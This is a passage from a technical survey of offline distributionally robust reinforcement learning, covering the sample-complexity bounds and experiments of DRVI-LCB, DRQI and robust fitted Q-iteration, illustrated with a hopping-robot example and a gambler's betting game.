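| Zhou and colleagues; Panaganti and Kalathil | $S^2A\,e^{1/(1-\gamma)}\big/\big((1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $3.5\times10^{15}$ |
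| Yang and colleagues | $S^2A\big/\big(P_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |
| Shi and Chi | $SA\big/\big(P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ |

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies the last two numbers by 10,000 and the first by about $10^{43}$. In Shi and Chi's bound, $P^\star_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability among the transitions that the best robust policy can encounter, so rare outcomes of actions this policy never takes do not affect it.

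### The steps of DRVI-LCB

Logged data rarely covers every action in every state. A hopping robot's log, for example, won't include every torque in every posture. Shi and Chi's algorithm, distributionally robust value iteration with a lower confidence bound (DRVI-LCB), handles these gaps by adding a pessimism penalty to the robust update.

The algorithm first estimates transition probabilities by counting. If the log contains action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, the estimated probability of a next state is the fraction of those records in which it followed. The proof for discounted problems assumes independent records, but records from a single run are dependent because each one starts where the last ended. For tasks of fixed length, Shi and Chi handle this with a thinning procedure from Li and colleagues (2022). It splits the runs into two halves and uses the counts in the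 first half to decide how many transitions to keep from the second. This can discard a lot of data. With 51 states, 100 steps and a failure probability of 1%, the procedure drops every state that occurs fewer than about 1,300 times at a given step in the first half.

DRVI-LCB then builds a KL ball of fixed radius $\rho$ around each estimated distribution, $\hat{\mathcal P}_{s,a}$, and repeats the update

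$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\hat{\mathcal P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')\hat V(s')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\},\qquad \hat V(s)=\max_a\hat Q(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ estimates the robust value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and $b(s,a)$ is the penalty. The KL dual gives the minimum. The update is still a contraction because the penalty does not depend on the current values. Starting from zero, the values are within $\gamma^m/(1-\gamma)$ of their limit after $m$ rounds, so at $\gamma=0.9$, 66 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01. The final policy picks the action with the highest $\hat Q$ in each state.

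Apart from smaller terms, the penalty is

$$b(s,a)\approx\min\left\{\frac{c}{\rho(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\hat P_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a sufficiently large constant, $L$ is a logarithmic factor and $\hat P_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among the recorded next states. A pair that never occurs in the log gets a penalty of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since that is the highest possible value, the algorithm has no reason to choose the action.

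We can see where this formula comes from by looking at the error in the KL dual. Replacing the true distribution $p$ by the estimate $\hat p$ changes the dual expression, for a given $\lambda$, by

$$\lambda\left|\log\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat p}[e^{-V/\lambda}]}{\mathbb E_{p}[e^{-V/\lambda}]}\right|.$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the ratios $\hat p(s')/p(s')$, so it is no further from 1 than the worst ratio. After $n$ visits, the observed frequency of a next state with probability $p(s')$ typically has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(s')}$. This error is largest for the rarest next state, so the dual error is about $\lambda/\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}$ or less, where $p_{\min}$ is that state's probability. No exponential appears because the argument uses only relative errors.

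We still need to bound $\lambda$. Since $V$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so is the term $-\lambda\log\mathbb E_p[e^{-V/\lambda}]$. The dual expression is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)-\lambda\rho$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expression approaches the lowest next-state value, which is at least 0, so the best $\lambda$ is at most $1/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. Multiplying this bound by the relative error gives the penalty.

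The product $\hat P_{\min}(s,a)N(s,a)$ is the number of times the rarest recorded next state occurred. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.1$ and $c=L=1$, the penalty stays at its cap of 10 until that number reaches 100. If the rarest landing of a hop has probability 0.01, this takes about 10,000 hops, and until then the algorithm assigns the hop a value of zero. A single landing in a new state after 10,000 ordinary ones also puts the penalty back at its cap, because the rarest recorded next state has then occurred only once.

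### Coverage of one policy under many kernels

With the penalty, the log only has to cover the best robust policy well. If the penalty is large enough, the algorithm's value estimate is never above the true robust value of the policy it returns. The returned policy can therefore fall short of the best one by at most the amount the algorithm underestimates the best policy's value. That amount is at most about twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's trajectory, so penalties for other actions don't add to it.

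Under a changed kernel, though, the best robust policy may visit the states in different proportions. Shi and Chi define the robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient as

$$C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}=\max_{s,a,\;P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\min\{d^\star_P(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)}.$$

The numerator uses $d^\star_P(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the best robust policy spends on the state-action pair $(s,a)$ under kernel $P$. The denominator, $d^{\mathrm b}(s,a)$, is the pair's share of the log. Suppose the hopper has 100 states and, with the stiffest knee in the ball, the best robust policy spends 20% of its time taking one action in one crouched state. If that pair makes up 0.1% of the log, the unclipped ratio is 200. Clipping the numerator at $1/S=0.01$ reduces the ratio to 10.

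If the log lacks a pair that the policy would visit under some kernel in the ball, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A KL ball contains no transition that is impossible under the nominal kernel, so the additional data only has to cover postures that the policy already reaches, though rarely, in the laboratory. Such a posture may become common in the worst case, and the log must then contain many examples of it. The coefficient is therefore generally larger than in ordinary offline learning, where $\rho=0$ and the data has to cover only one kernel.

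Shi and Chi prove that DRVI-LCB finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value when

$$N\gtrsim\frac{S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\varepsilon^2},$$

as long as $\varepsilon$ is small. Take 100 states, a coverage coefficient of 1, a smallest probability of 0.01, $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The formula gives $4\times10^{10}$ transitions before constants and logarithms. A robot that records 100 transitions per second would need almost 13 years.

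The penalty alone determines the required sample size. Penalties add up over an effective horizon of 10 steps, so a total error of 0.5 allows about 0.05 per step. The penalty here is $1000/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, which falls to 0.05 after $4\times10^8$ visits to a state-action pair. With a coverage coefficient of 1, each pair that matters makes up about a hundredth of the log, so the log needs about $4\times10^{10}$ samples.

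The theorem also has a burn-in requirement, a minimum log size that does not depend on $\varepsilon$. To get this minimum, multiply the smallest share of the log that any logged pair has by the smallest transition probability from the logged pairs, then take the inverse of the product. If both are 0.01, the minimum is only 10,000 transitions. But the rarest logged pair counts even if no good policy would use it. If its share were one in a million and the smallest transition probability were still 0.01, the minimum would be $10^8$.

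Shi and Chi stress that their bound is linear in the number of states, whereas earlier ones were quadratic. Their bound is linear only when $P^\star_{\min}$ stays the same as $S$ grows. If some action of the best policy can lead to any of the $S$ states, the smallest of those transition probabilities is at most $1/S$, so $S/P^\star_{\min}$ is at least $S^2$. Dividing the hopper's joint angles into finer intervals would have this effect to some degree, since each hop could then end in more distinct states.

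### Lower bounds and small radii

To find out whether so much data is really necessary, Shi and Chi construct families of hard problems and prove that no algorithm can solve all of them with fewer transitions than a certain number. For a radius of at most $(1-\gamma)/20$, the number is

$$\frac{S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

the same rate as for ordinary offline learning. For a radius between $\log(1/P^\star_{\min})-6$ and $\log(1/P^\star_{\min})-5$, it is

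$$\frac{S\,C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\rho^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At these large radii, DRVI-LCB's requirement is higher only by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the dependence on the smallest probability is real.

A KL adversary magnifies rare events, so learning about them takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, a ball of radius 0.34 raised the hopper's fall rate from 0.1% to 9.4%. A nominal rate of 0.2% would rise to 11.0%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points under the nominal kernel thus becomes 1.6 points in the worst case, and telling the two nominal rates apart takes several thousand hops.

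Neither lower bound covers the numerical example. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first applies only up to $\rho=0.005$, and the second would need a negative radius because $\log(1/0.01)$ is 4.6. The theorem also requires an effective horizon of at least $2e^8$, or about 6,000 steps. We therefore don't know whether any algorithm could solve the example with far fewer than $4\times10^{10}$ transitions. For the same values of $S$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the ordinary offline rate gives $4\times10^5$ transitions. Shi and Chi list a lower bound for all radii among the open problems.

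The upper bound is far too high for very small radii. Its factor $1/\rho^2$ goes to infinity as $\rho$ goes to zero, but a ball of radius zero contains only the nominal kernel, so the task becomes ordinary offline learning, which takes a finite amount of data.

The gap is already enormous at small positive radii. By Pinsker's inequality, a kernel within KL distance $\rho$ of the nominal one differs from it by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ in total variation. This changes the value of any policy by at most $\gamma\sqrt{\rho/2}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is less than 0.25 when $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=1.5\times10^{-5}$. An ordinary offline algorithm that gets within 0.25 of the best nominal value is therefore within 0.5 of the best robust value. It needs about 1.6 million transitions in the example, while the formula for DRVI-LCB gives $1.8\times10^{18}$.

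The factor comes from the bound on $\lambda$. As the ball shrinks, the largest permitted $\lambda$ grows without limit, and the proof multiplies the relative error by it. For large $\lambda$, however, the KL dual is close to an ordinary mean minus $\lambda\rho$, and the sampling error of an ordinary mean does not grow with $\lambda$. The proof therefore overstates the sampling error at small radii. The penalty in DRVI-LCB does the same, so the algorithm is much too cautious when the radius is tiny. Shi and Chi mention a later algorithm for simulator data whose bound no longer depends on the radius once the radius is small enough, although its dependence on the smallest probability is worse.

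### The gambler's problem

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on a small betting game. A gambler with a balance between 0 and 50 stakes part of it on each flip of a coin, winning the stake on heads and losing it on tails. The game ends at 0, at 50 or after 100 flips, and only reaching 50 earns a reward. In the nominal kernel, the coin comes up heads with probability 0.6.

Tests at radius 0.1, repeated ten times, compared DRVI-LCB with the same robust algorithm without the penalty. With 100 samples for each balance, stake and step, DRVI-LCB came closer to the best robust value from every starting balance. Both algorithms improved as the samples increased to 5,000, but DRVI-LCB did much better with few samples. It also did better when learning from complete games played with random stakes, especially when there were few games. DRVI-LCB did better for every size of game from 25 to 250 states as well.

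These logs contain 100 samples for each of the 625 combinations of a balance and a positive stake at each of 100 steps, or 6.25 million flips of the same coin in total. Anyone who knew that there was only one coin could use all the flips to estimate its probability of heads almost perfectly. The algorithm has little data for each estimate because it estimates every combination separately, just as the rectangular adversary may choose a different coin for each.

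In another test, Shi and Chi changed the coin after training. They trained robust policies on 1,000 samples per combination and step, with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, then had them play 3,000 games with each of several coins whose probability of heads ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. For comparison, they used the optimal policy for the nominal coin, computed from the exact model. This policy won most often when the coin was close to the nominal one, but did much worse than the robust policies once the probability of heads dropped below about 0.5. Small stakes work well with a favourable coin because the advantage builds up over many flips, but they almost guarantee ruin with an unfavourable one.

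In this game, a KL ball of radius 0.01 around the nominal coin includes coins with a heads probability as low as 0.53, and a ball of radius 0.2 includes coins as low as 0.29. Most of the altered coins were therefore inside the larger ball, so the guarantee for that radius applies to them. The test supports the theory in a case where a single number describes the change and the experimenter knows how large that change will be.

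### Whether robustness itself costs data

A log can contain too little data because it covers some state-action pairs poorly or because a worst case is harder to estimate than an average. A simulator that can be queried for any state-action pair removes the first problem. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes such a simulator to compare how much data robust and ordinary learning need. Its algorithm estimates the transition kernel from the same number of samples for each pair and runs the robust update without a penalty. How the data requirements compare depends on the divergence used to define the uncertainty set.

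For total variation sets, about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\,\frac1\rho\Big\}$$

transitions are enough, and Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithms. For radii up to about $1-\gamma$, this equals the ordinary requirement. For larger radii it is smaller. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust policy takes a tenth as much data as the ordinary one. The factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$ that worried Panaganti and Kalathil was therefore due to their proof.

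Robust learning can be cheaper because a strong adversary makes states more alike. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values of any state. Whatever the policy does, the adversary can send it to the worst state with probability $\rho$, so $M\le1+\gamma\big((1-\rho)M+\rho m\big)$. Subtracting $m$ from both sides and using $m\ge0$ gives

$$M-m\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the values of any two states differ by at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary problem. When next-state values differ less, estimating their mean takes fewer samples.

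The saving depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. If we instead want the error to be 1% of each problem's largest possible spread in values, the robust problem needs ten times as much data as the ordinary one. The allowed error is 1 in the ordinary problem, which takes $10^6$ transitions per state-action pair according to its formula, but only about 0.1 in the robust problem, which takes $10^7$.

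For chi-square sets, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues prove that $SA(1+\rho)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions are enough. At a radius of about 1, their lower bound matches this, so robust learning takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as ordinary learning, or 100 times as much at $\gamma=0.99$. For very large radii, the lower bound is $SA\rho/\varepsilon^2$, which grows without limit as the radius increases. This is again because the adversary magnifies rare events. A chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary assign probability 1 to any next state whose nominal probability is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. As the radius grows, rarer next states can decide the worst case, and it takes about $1+\rho$ samples to see one of them once.

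The choice of divergence thus affects both how much data a robust policy needs and which changes it protects against. Total variation requires relatively little data, partly because its adversary can move the same amount of probability to the worst state after every action, however unlikely that state was. The learner therefore does not need to estimate how rare each outcome is. Robust learning may be worthwhile even where it requires a lot of data. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the optimal policy for the nominal kernel can be as bad as a random one in the worst case.

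Shi and colleagues' bounds assume a simulator that supplies as many samples of a rare posture as of a common one, so they don't apply directly to a log with gaps. Shi and Chi mention learning from data with partial coverage under total variation and chi-square sets as future work.

### Ambiguity sets for estimation error alone

Some algorithms for ordinary offline learning also minimize over an ambiguity set, but only to account for limited data. The set's radius shrinks as more data accumulate, and the proofs concern the return in the environment that produced the data. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2023) takes this approach, as does *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) with its DRQI algorithm. Both papers require the data to cover only a single policy, under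 the nominal kernel.

Wang and Zou first use a total variation ball around the observed frequencies with radius

$$\rho(s,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{8\,N(s,a)}}\right\},$$

which is large enough to contain the nominal kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. The worst case over this ball is then a lower bound on the policy's value in the logged environment. For actions with no data, the algorithm assumes zero reward and no escape from the current state. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.34 after 1,000 visits and 0.034 after 100,000.

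Like Iyengar's confidence ball, this one shrinks as data accumulates until it excludes the cold-weather kernel, whereas the ball in DRVI-LCB keeps the same radius. If we again treat the estimate as exact, a kernel that shifts 0.1 of probability from landing to falling is excluded after about 11,000 visits.

For the total variation ball, the requirement is $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, where $C$ is the ordinary single-policy coverage coefficient. Panaganti and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for DRQI with four kinds of ball. For KL and chi-square, they add a small number to every count before computing frequencies. This gives some probability to next states missing from the log, so a ball around the estimate can include them. They also found an error in an earlier version of Wang and Zou's proof, which applied an inequality for single random numbers to a whole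 distribution and so lost a factor of $S$. The later version of the theorem includes it.

Wang and Zou then obtain a better bound by using a ball that may not contain the nominal kernel. They argue that the algorithm only needs a worst-case value that is almost a lower bound on the true one, so the ball must allow for the error in just a single number, the mean next value. After $n$ visits, this error is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/n}$. A chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ lowers the mean by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, so a radius proportional to $1/n$ gives a reduction of the right size. For total variation, the reduction is proportional to the radius, so the radius would have to shrink more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$.

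The chi-square version needs $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, which is the best possible rate for ordinary offline learning. With 100 states, $C=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is $4\times10^5$, a hundred-thousandth of the number for DRVI-LCB. Unlike the DRVI-LCB bound, however, this one guarantees nothing once the knee stiffens. It also applies only after a burn-in of about $1/\big((1-\gamma)SC\mu_{\min}^2\big)$ transitions, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest state-action pair in the log. Panaganti and colleagues criticize the dependence on $\mu_{\min}^2$. If the rarest pair makes up 0.01% of the log, the burn-in is $10^7$ transitions, 25 times the $4\times10^5$ above.

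Wang and Zou point out that the minimum over a ball can be written as an ordinary expected value minus a penalty, so their method resembles one that subtracts a penalty directly. They tested it on a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions, and on Frozen Lake, a game in which a walker crosses a slippery $4\times4$ grid without falling into holes. One kind of log came from random actions. In the other, half the actions were optimal and half were a single randomly chosen action. They added 40 transitions at a time and averaged over ten runs. Consistent with the resemblance, their method and a penalty method by Li and colleagues (2022) approached the optimal policy at similar speeds. Ordinary dynamic programming on the estimated kernel was much slower and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

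Panaganti and colleagues also tested DRQI on Frozen Lake, with the radius taken directly from the proof. When half the logged actions were optimal and half random, DRQI learned the optimal policy from roughly 4,000 transitions, while ordinary value iteration had not converged after 100,000. DRQI did better than one penalty method and slightly worse than another, though both penalty methods needed some tuning of their constants. When every state-action pair had the same number of samples, ordinary value iteration succeeded with less data than DRQI, and DRQI beat both penalty methods.

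The 4,000 transitions are far below what the theorem requires. Frozen Lake has 16 states, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound would be at least $2.6\times10^8$ even without its constants. A worst-case bound has to hold for the hardest problem of a given size, and Frozen Lake is evidently much easier. As in Wang and Zou's experiments, the policies were tested under the same transition dynamics that generated the data.

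## Robust fitted Q-iteration: the algorithm and its guarantee

Algorithms that count transitions, such as DRVI-LCB and DRQI, need the same state-action pairs to recur many times, which almost never happens in a real hopper's log. A grid fine enough to control the robot would have far too many cells to count transitions in each one. The usual solution is to represent values with a parameterized function, such as a neural network, so that a record from one posture also informs the estimates for similar postures.

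In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti and colleagues do this for total variation sets. To their knowledge, their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), was the first with a performance guarantee for offline robust learning with function approximation and arbitrarily large state spaces. They posted the paper in August 2022 and revised it that October. The theorem and algorithm described here are from the revision.

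### A second regression for the worst case

RFQI extends fitted Q-iteration (FQI), a standard method of ordinary offline learning. FQI learns a Q-function $f(s,a)$, which estimates the value of each action in each state. It starts from $f_0=0$. In each round, it computes a target for every record from the current function and fits a new function to these targets by least squares:

$$f_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_b f_k(s'_i,b)-f(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

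The class $\mathcal F$ contains the functions the algorithm can choose from, for example all functions a network can represent as its weights vary. Each target is noisy because it depends on a single random next state. A least-squares fit averages out this noise, so with enough data $f_{k+1}$ comes close to the ordinary Bellman update of $f_k$.

For the robust update, write $V_k(s')=\max_b f_k(s',b)$. With a fail state, the total variation dual is the maximum over caps $\eta$ of $\mathbb E[\min(V_k,\eta)]-\rho\eta$, and the best cap differs from one state-action pair to the next. A separate search for every pair would take too long, and one logged next state per pair would not be enough for it anyway. RFQI instead learns a function $g(s,a)$ that supplies the cap for all pairs at once. It minimizes the dual loss

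$$\hat L_{\text{dual}}(g;f_k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\big(g(s_i,a_i)-V_k(s'_i)\big)_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

over a second class of functions, $\mathcal G$. Each term equals $-\big(\min(V_k,g)-\rho g\big)$, so a lower loss means a higher dual value. If $g$ could be any function, minimizing the expected loss would give the best cap at every pair that the log can contain, because the value of $g$ at one pair does not restrict its value at another. Panaganti and colleagues take the formal version of this step, which exchanges a minimum and an average, from a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets.

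This is the quantile regression loss, up to a constant. At a single state-action pair, raising the cap a little helps as long as the fraction of next-state values below it is less than $1-\rho$, so the best cap is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of those values. With $\rho=0.1$, $g$ learns their 90th percentile.

RFQI then fits the next Q-function with $g_k$ held fixed:

$$f_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(r_i+\gamma\big[\min\{V_k(s'_i),\,g_k(s_i,a_i)\}-\rho\,g_k(s_i,a_i)\big]-f(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

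Robust fitted Q-iteration alternates the two regressions for $K$ rounds and returns the policy that chooses the action maximizing $f_K$ in each state.

### One round by hand

Suppose the log has five long hops and five short ones from similar postures, each with a reward of 1. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.3$, and let $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ contain functions that assign one number to all long hops and one to all short hops. Under the current Q-function, the long hops ended in states worth 10, 9, 8, 6 and 0, where the state worth 0 is a fall. The short hops ended in states worth 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5.

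For the long hops, the dual loss is $-3.6$ at a cap of 8, $-3.7$ at 9 and $-3.6$ at 10, so the dual regression returns 9, which is the 0.7-quantile of the five values. Each target is then $1+0.9\,(\min\{V,9\}-2.7)$. For the short hops, the best cap is 6.

| | Long hops | Short hops |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state values | 10, 9, 8, 6, 0 | 7, 6, 6, 6, 5 |
| Learned cap $g$ | 9 | 6 |
| Robust targets | 6.67, 6.67, 5.77, 3.97, −1.43 | 4.78, 4.78, 4.78, 4.78, 3.88 |
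| New robust Q-value (mean target) | 4.33 | 4.60 |
| New ordinary Q-value | 6.94 | 6.40 |

FQI selects the long hop, while RFQI selects the short one. A single robust target means little by itself, as the negative target for the fall shows, but the mean of the targets is the correct worst-case value for the long hop. An adversary that turns the best 30% of long hops into falls lowers the mean next value from 6.6 to 3.7, which gives a worst-case value of $1+0.9\times3.7=4.33$.

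The result depends on how flexible $\mathcal G$ is. A class that is too simple makes the estimates too cautious. If $g$ had to be the same for all ten hops, any cap between 7 and 8 would minimize the loss, and the worst-case values would be too low by 0.25 on average. A class that can memorize the log removes much of the caution. If $g$ could take a different value for each record, it would memorize the next-state values. The worst-case means would then rise to 4.62 for long hops and 4.20 for short ones, and RFQI would choose the long hop instead of the short one.

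### The assumptions

Panaganti and colleagues assume independent records, rewards between 0 and 1, and finite but arbitrarily large sets of states and actions. They add four more conditions.

RFQI needs broad coverage, which can be written as $d_\pi(s,a)\le\sqrt C\,\mu(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and every policy $\pi$, including bad ones. Here $\mu$ is the pair's share of the log, $d_\pi$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends on it under the nominal kernel, and $C$ is a constant. A log from one competent controller fails this condition because some other policy throws the hopper backwards, and the log must contain those state-action pairs too.

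The constant $C$ also grows with the number of actions $A$. Consider the policy that always takes the action with the fewest records in the current state. There is at least one state where this policy spends at least as large a share of its time as the log does. The action it takes there appears in at most $1/A$ of the state's records, so $\sqrt C\ge A$ and $C\ge A^2$. If the hopper has three motors with ten torque levels each, $C$ is at least a million, and if the torques are continuous, no finite $C$ exists.

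The fail-state assumption rules out tasks in which the robot can always get up again. Because of this assumption, the log only has to cover visits under the nominal kernel, while Shi and Chi's coefficient for KL sets ranges over every kernel in the ball. A worst-case kernel in the total variation ball can be built by moving probability from good next states to the fail state alone. Every other posture then occurs at most as often as it did in the laboratory. The ball also contains kernels that make awkward postures more common, but none of them is worse for the policy than this one.

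**Approximate completeness.** For every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, some function in $\mathcal F$ must match the robust update of $f$ with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm c}$ over the log's distribution. This rules out classes that can represent the optimal robust Q-function but not the updates that lead to it. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ may not help, because $\mathcal F$ must then also approximate the update of each added function. Together with coverage, completeness implies that $\mathcal F$ contains a good approximation to the optimal robust Q-function.

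**Approximate dual realizability** requires that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, the best $g$ in $\mathcal G$ has an expected dual loss within $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ of the lowest possible. This rules out classes $\mathcal G$ that are too simple to represent how the quantile varies across state-action pairs. If the problem consisted only of the ten hops, the single shared cap would make $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ at least 0.25.

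### The bound

Let $J^\pi$ be the robust value of policy $\pi$, averaged over starting states, and let $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ be the numbers of functions in the two classes. Panaganti and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy $\pi_K$ that RFQI returns after $K$ rounds satisfies

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\le\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,\big(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_{\mathrm c}}+\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}},$$

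where $\pi^*$ is the best robust policy.

The term with $\gamma^K$ is the error from stopping after $K$ rounds. At $\gamma=0.99$, this error takes 917 rounds to fall below 1, a hundredth of the largest possible value. Additional rounds require only more computation.

The term with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm c}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ comes from the limits of the function classes, so a longer log does not reduce it. Richer classes can reduce it, but they increase the sampling error because they contain more functions.

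The last term is that sampling error. If we set it equal to $\varepsilon$ and solve for $N$, we get

$$N=\frac{4608\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error or the radius quadruples the amount of logged data required, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by 64. The size of the function classes matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. For example, each network parameter stored with 32 bits adds about 22 to $\log|\mathcal F|$. The theorem assumes finite classes, but Panaganti and colleagues note that covering numbers could replace the class sizes when the classes are infinite.

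The sample complexity stated in the RFQI paper has $(1-\gamma)^4$ where this formula has $(1-\gamma)^6$, because the paper asks for a gap of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the permitted error grows with the effective horizon. The paper's statement also leaves out $C$. It is not directly comparable with the earlier bounds for finite problems, which are for a gap of $\varepsilon$ and assume equal samples for every state-action pair. With $\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)$ set to about $SA$ for a problem with $S$ states, the stated requirement is smaller than those bounds by a factor of $S$. For a gap of $\varepsilon$, however, RFQI's requirement has two more factors of the effective horizon than those bounds, as well as the factor $C\ge A^2$.

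### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the loss in robust value by the errors in the learned Q-function. The final policy takes the action that $f_K$ rates highest. If that action is not the best one, $f_K$ overestimates its value, underestimates the best action's value, or both, so the loss at that step is at most the sum of the errors for the two actions. Losses at later steps propagate through the nominal kernel because the adversary moves probability only to the fail state, where both value functions being compared are zero. Summing the discounted losses gives a total of at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error over a policy's visits.

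The error in the Q-function builds up over the rounds. Each robust update multiplies the inherited error by at most $\gamma$, and the two regressions then add new errors. These new errors are small on average over the logged data, but they can be larger by a factor of $\sqrt C$ on the state-action pairs a policy visits. The proof needs coverage only to bound this increase. Summing over rounds contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

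For the dual regression, the proof uses the fact that every cap gives a lower bound on the worst case. Apart from sampling noise, an update with an imperfect $g$ can therefore be too low but never too high. Its average error is exactly $\gamma$ times the amount by which the expected dual loss of $g$ exceeds the minimum, so minimizing the loss also minimizes this error. Standard results on learning from samples bound the excess loss by a term of order $1/\sqrt N$ plus $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$.

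A least-squares argument based on Bernstein's inequality gives a sampling error of the same order for the Q-regression. The logarithm appears because the bounds have to hold for all candidate functions at once, as in Panaganti and Kalathil's proof for finite problems. The remaining factor of $1/(\rho(1-\gamma))$ is the range of the regression targets.

The theorem's final bound lacks a factor of 2 that appears in the first step of the proof, and it also omits the sampling error of the dual regression. Including both makes the sampling term up to about 3.4 times as large but doesn't change how the bound depends on $N$, $\rho$ or $\gamma$.

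The proof also needs stronger versions of two assumptions. It applies coverage to the pairs that a policy visits at each step, whereas the assumption limits only the discounted average over all steps. It also applies completeness to the update with any $g$ in $\mathcal G$, not just to the exact robust update. If $\mathcal G$ contains very large functions, no class $\mathcal F$ with values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ can satisfy this stronger completeness assumption, because a cap $g$ far above every value makes the update strongly negative.

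### The price of robustness in the bound

Panaganti and colleagues compare their result with a bound for ordinary FQI by Chen and Jiang (2019), which rests on similar coverage and completeness assumptions. In the units where the permitted gap is $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and without constants, ordinary FQI needs

$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{transitions, and RFQI needs}\quad\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

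The additional $\log|\mathcal G|$ comes from learning a second function. Panaganti and colleagues also attribute the factor $1/\rho^2$ to robustness, but it can't reflect a real increase in difficulty at small radii, and neither can the same factor in the KL bound for DRVI-LCB.

The factor again comes from the range that the proof allows the dual variable. Panaganti and colleagues let $g$ take values up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, but the best cap is a quantile of next-state values, which never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Restricting $\mathcal G$ to functions bounded by that level therefore excludes no optimal cap. The targets then stay within a range of at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ for every radius, and the same argument gives a sampling term without $1/\rho$. So the theorem gives no reason to think that learning a robust policy takes much more data than learning an ordinary one when coverage is this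 broad. For total variation sets with simulator data, Shi and colleagues proved that it takes no more.

Panaganti and colleagues leave lower bounds and other divergences to future work. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) later analysed a class of divergences with general function approximation, using divergence regularization instead of a fixed radius.

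### The implemented version

The algorithm in the theorem solves both regressions exactly in every round. For their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues built a neural-network version on existing code for two ordinary offline algorithms, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) and pessimistic Q-learning (PQL).

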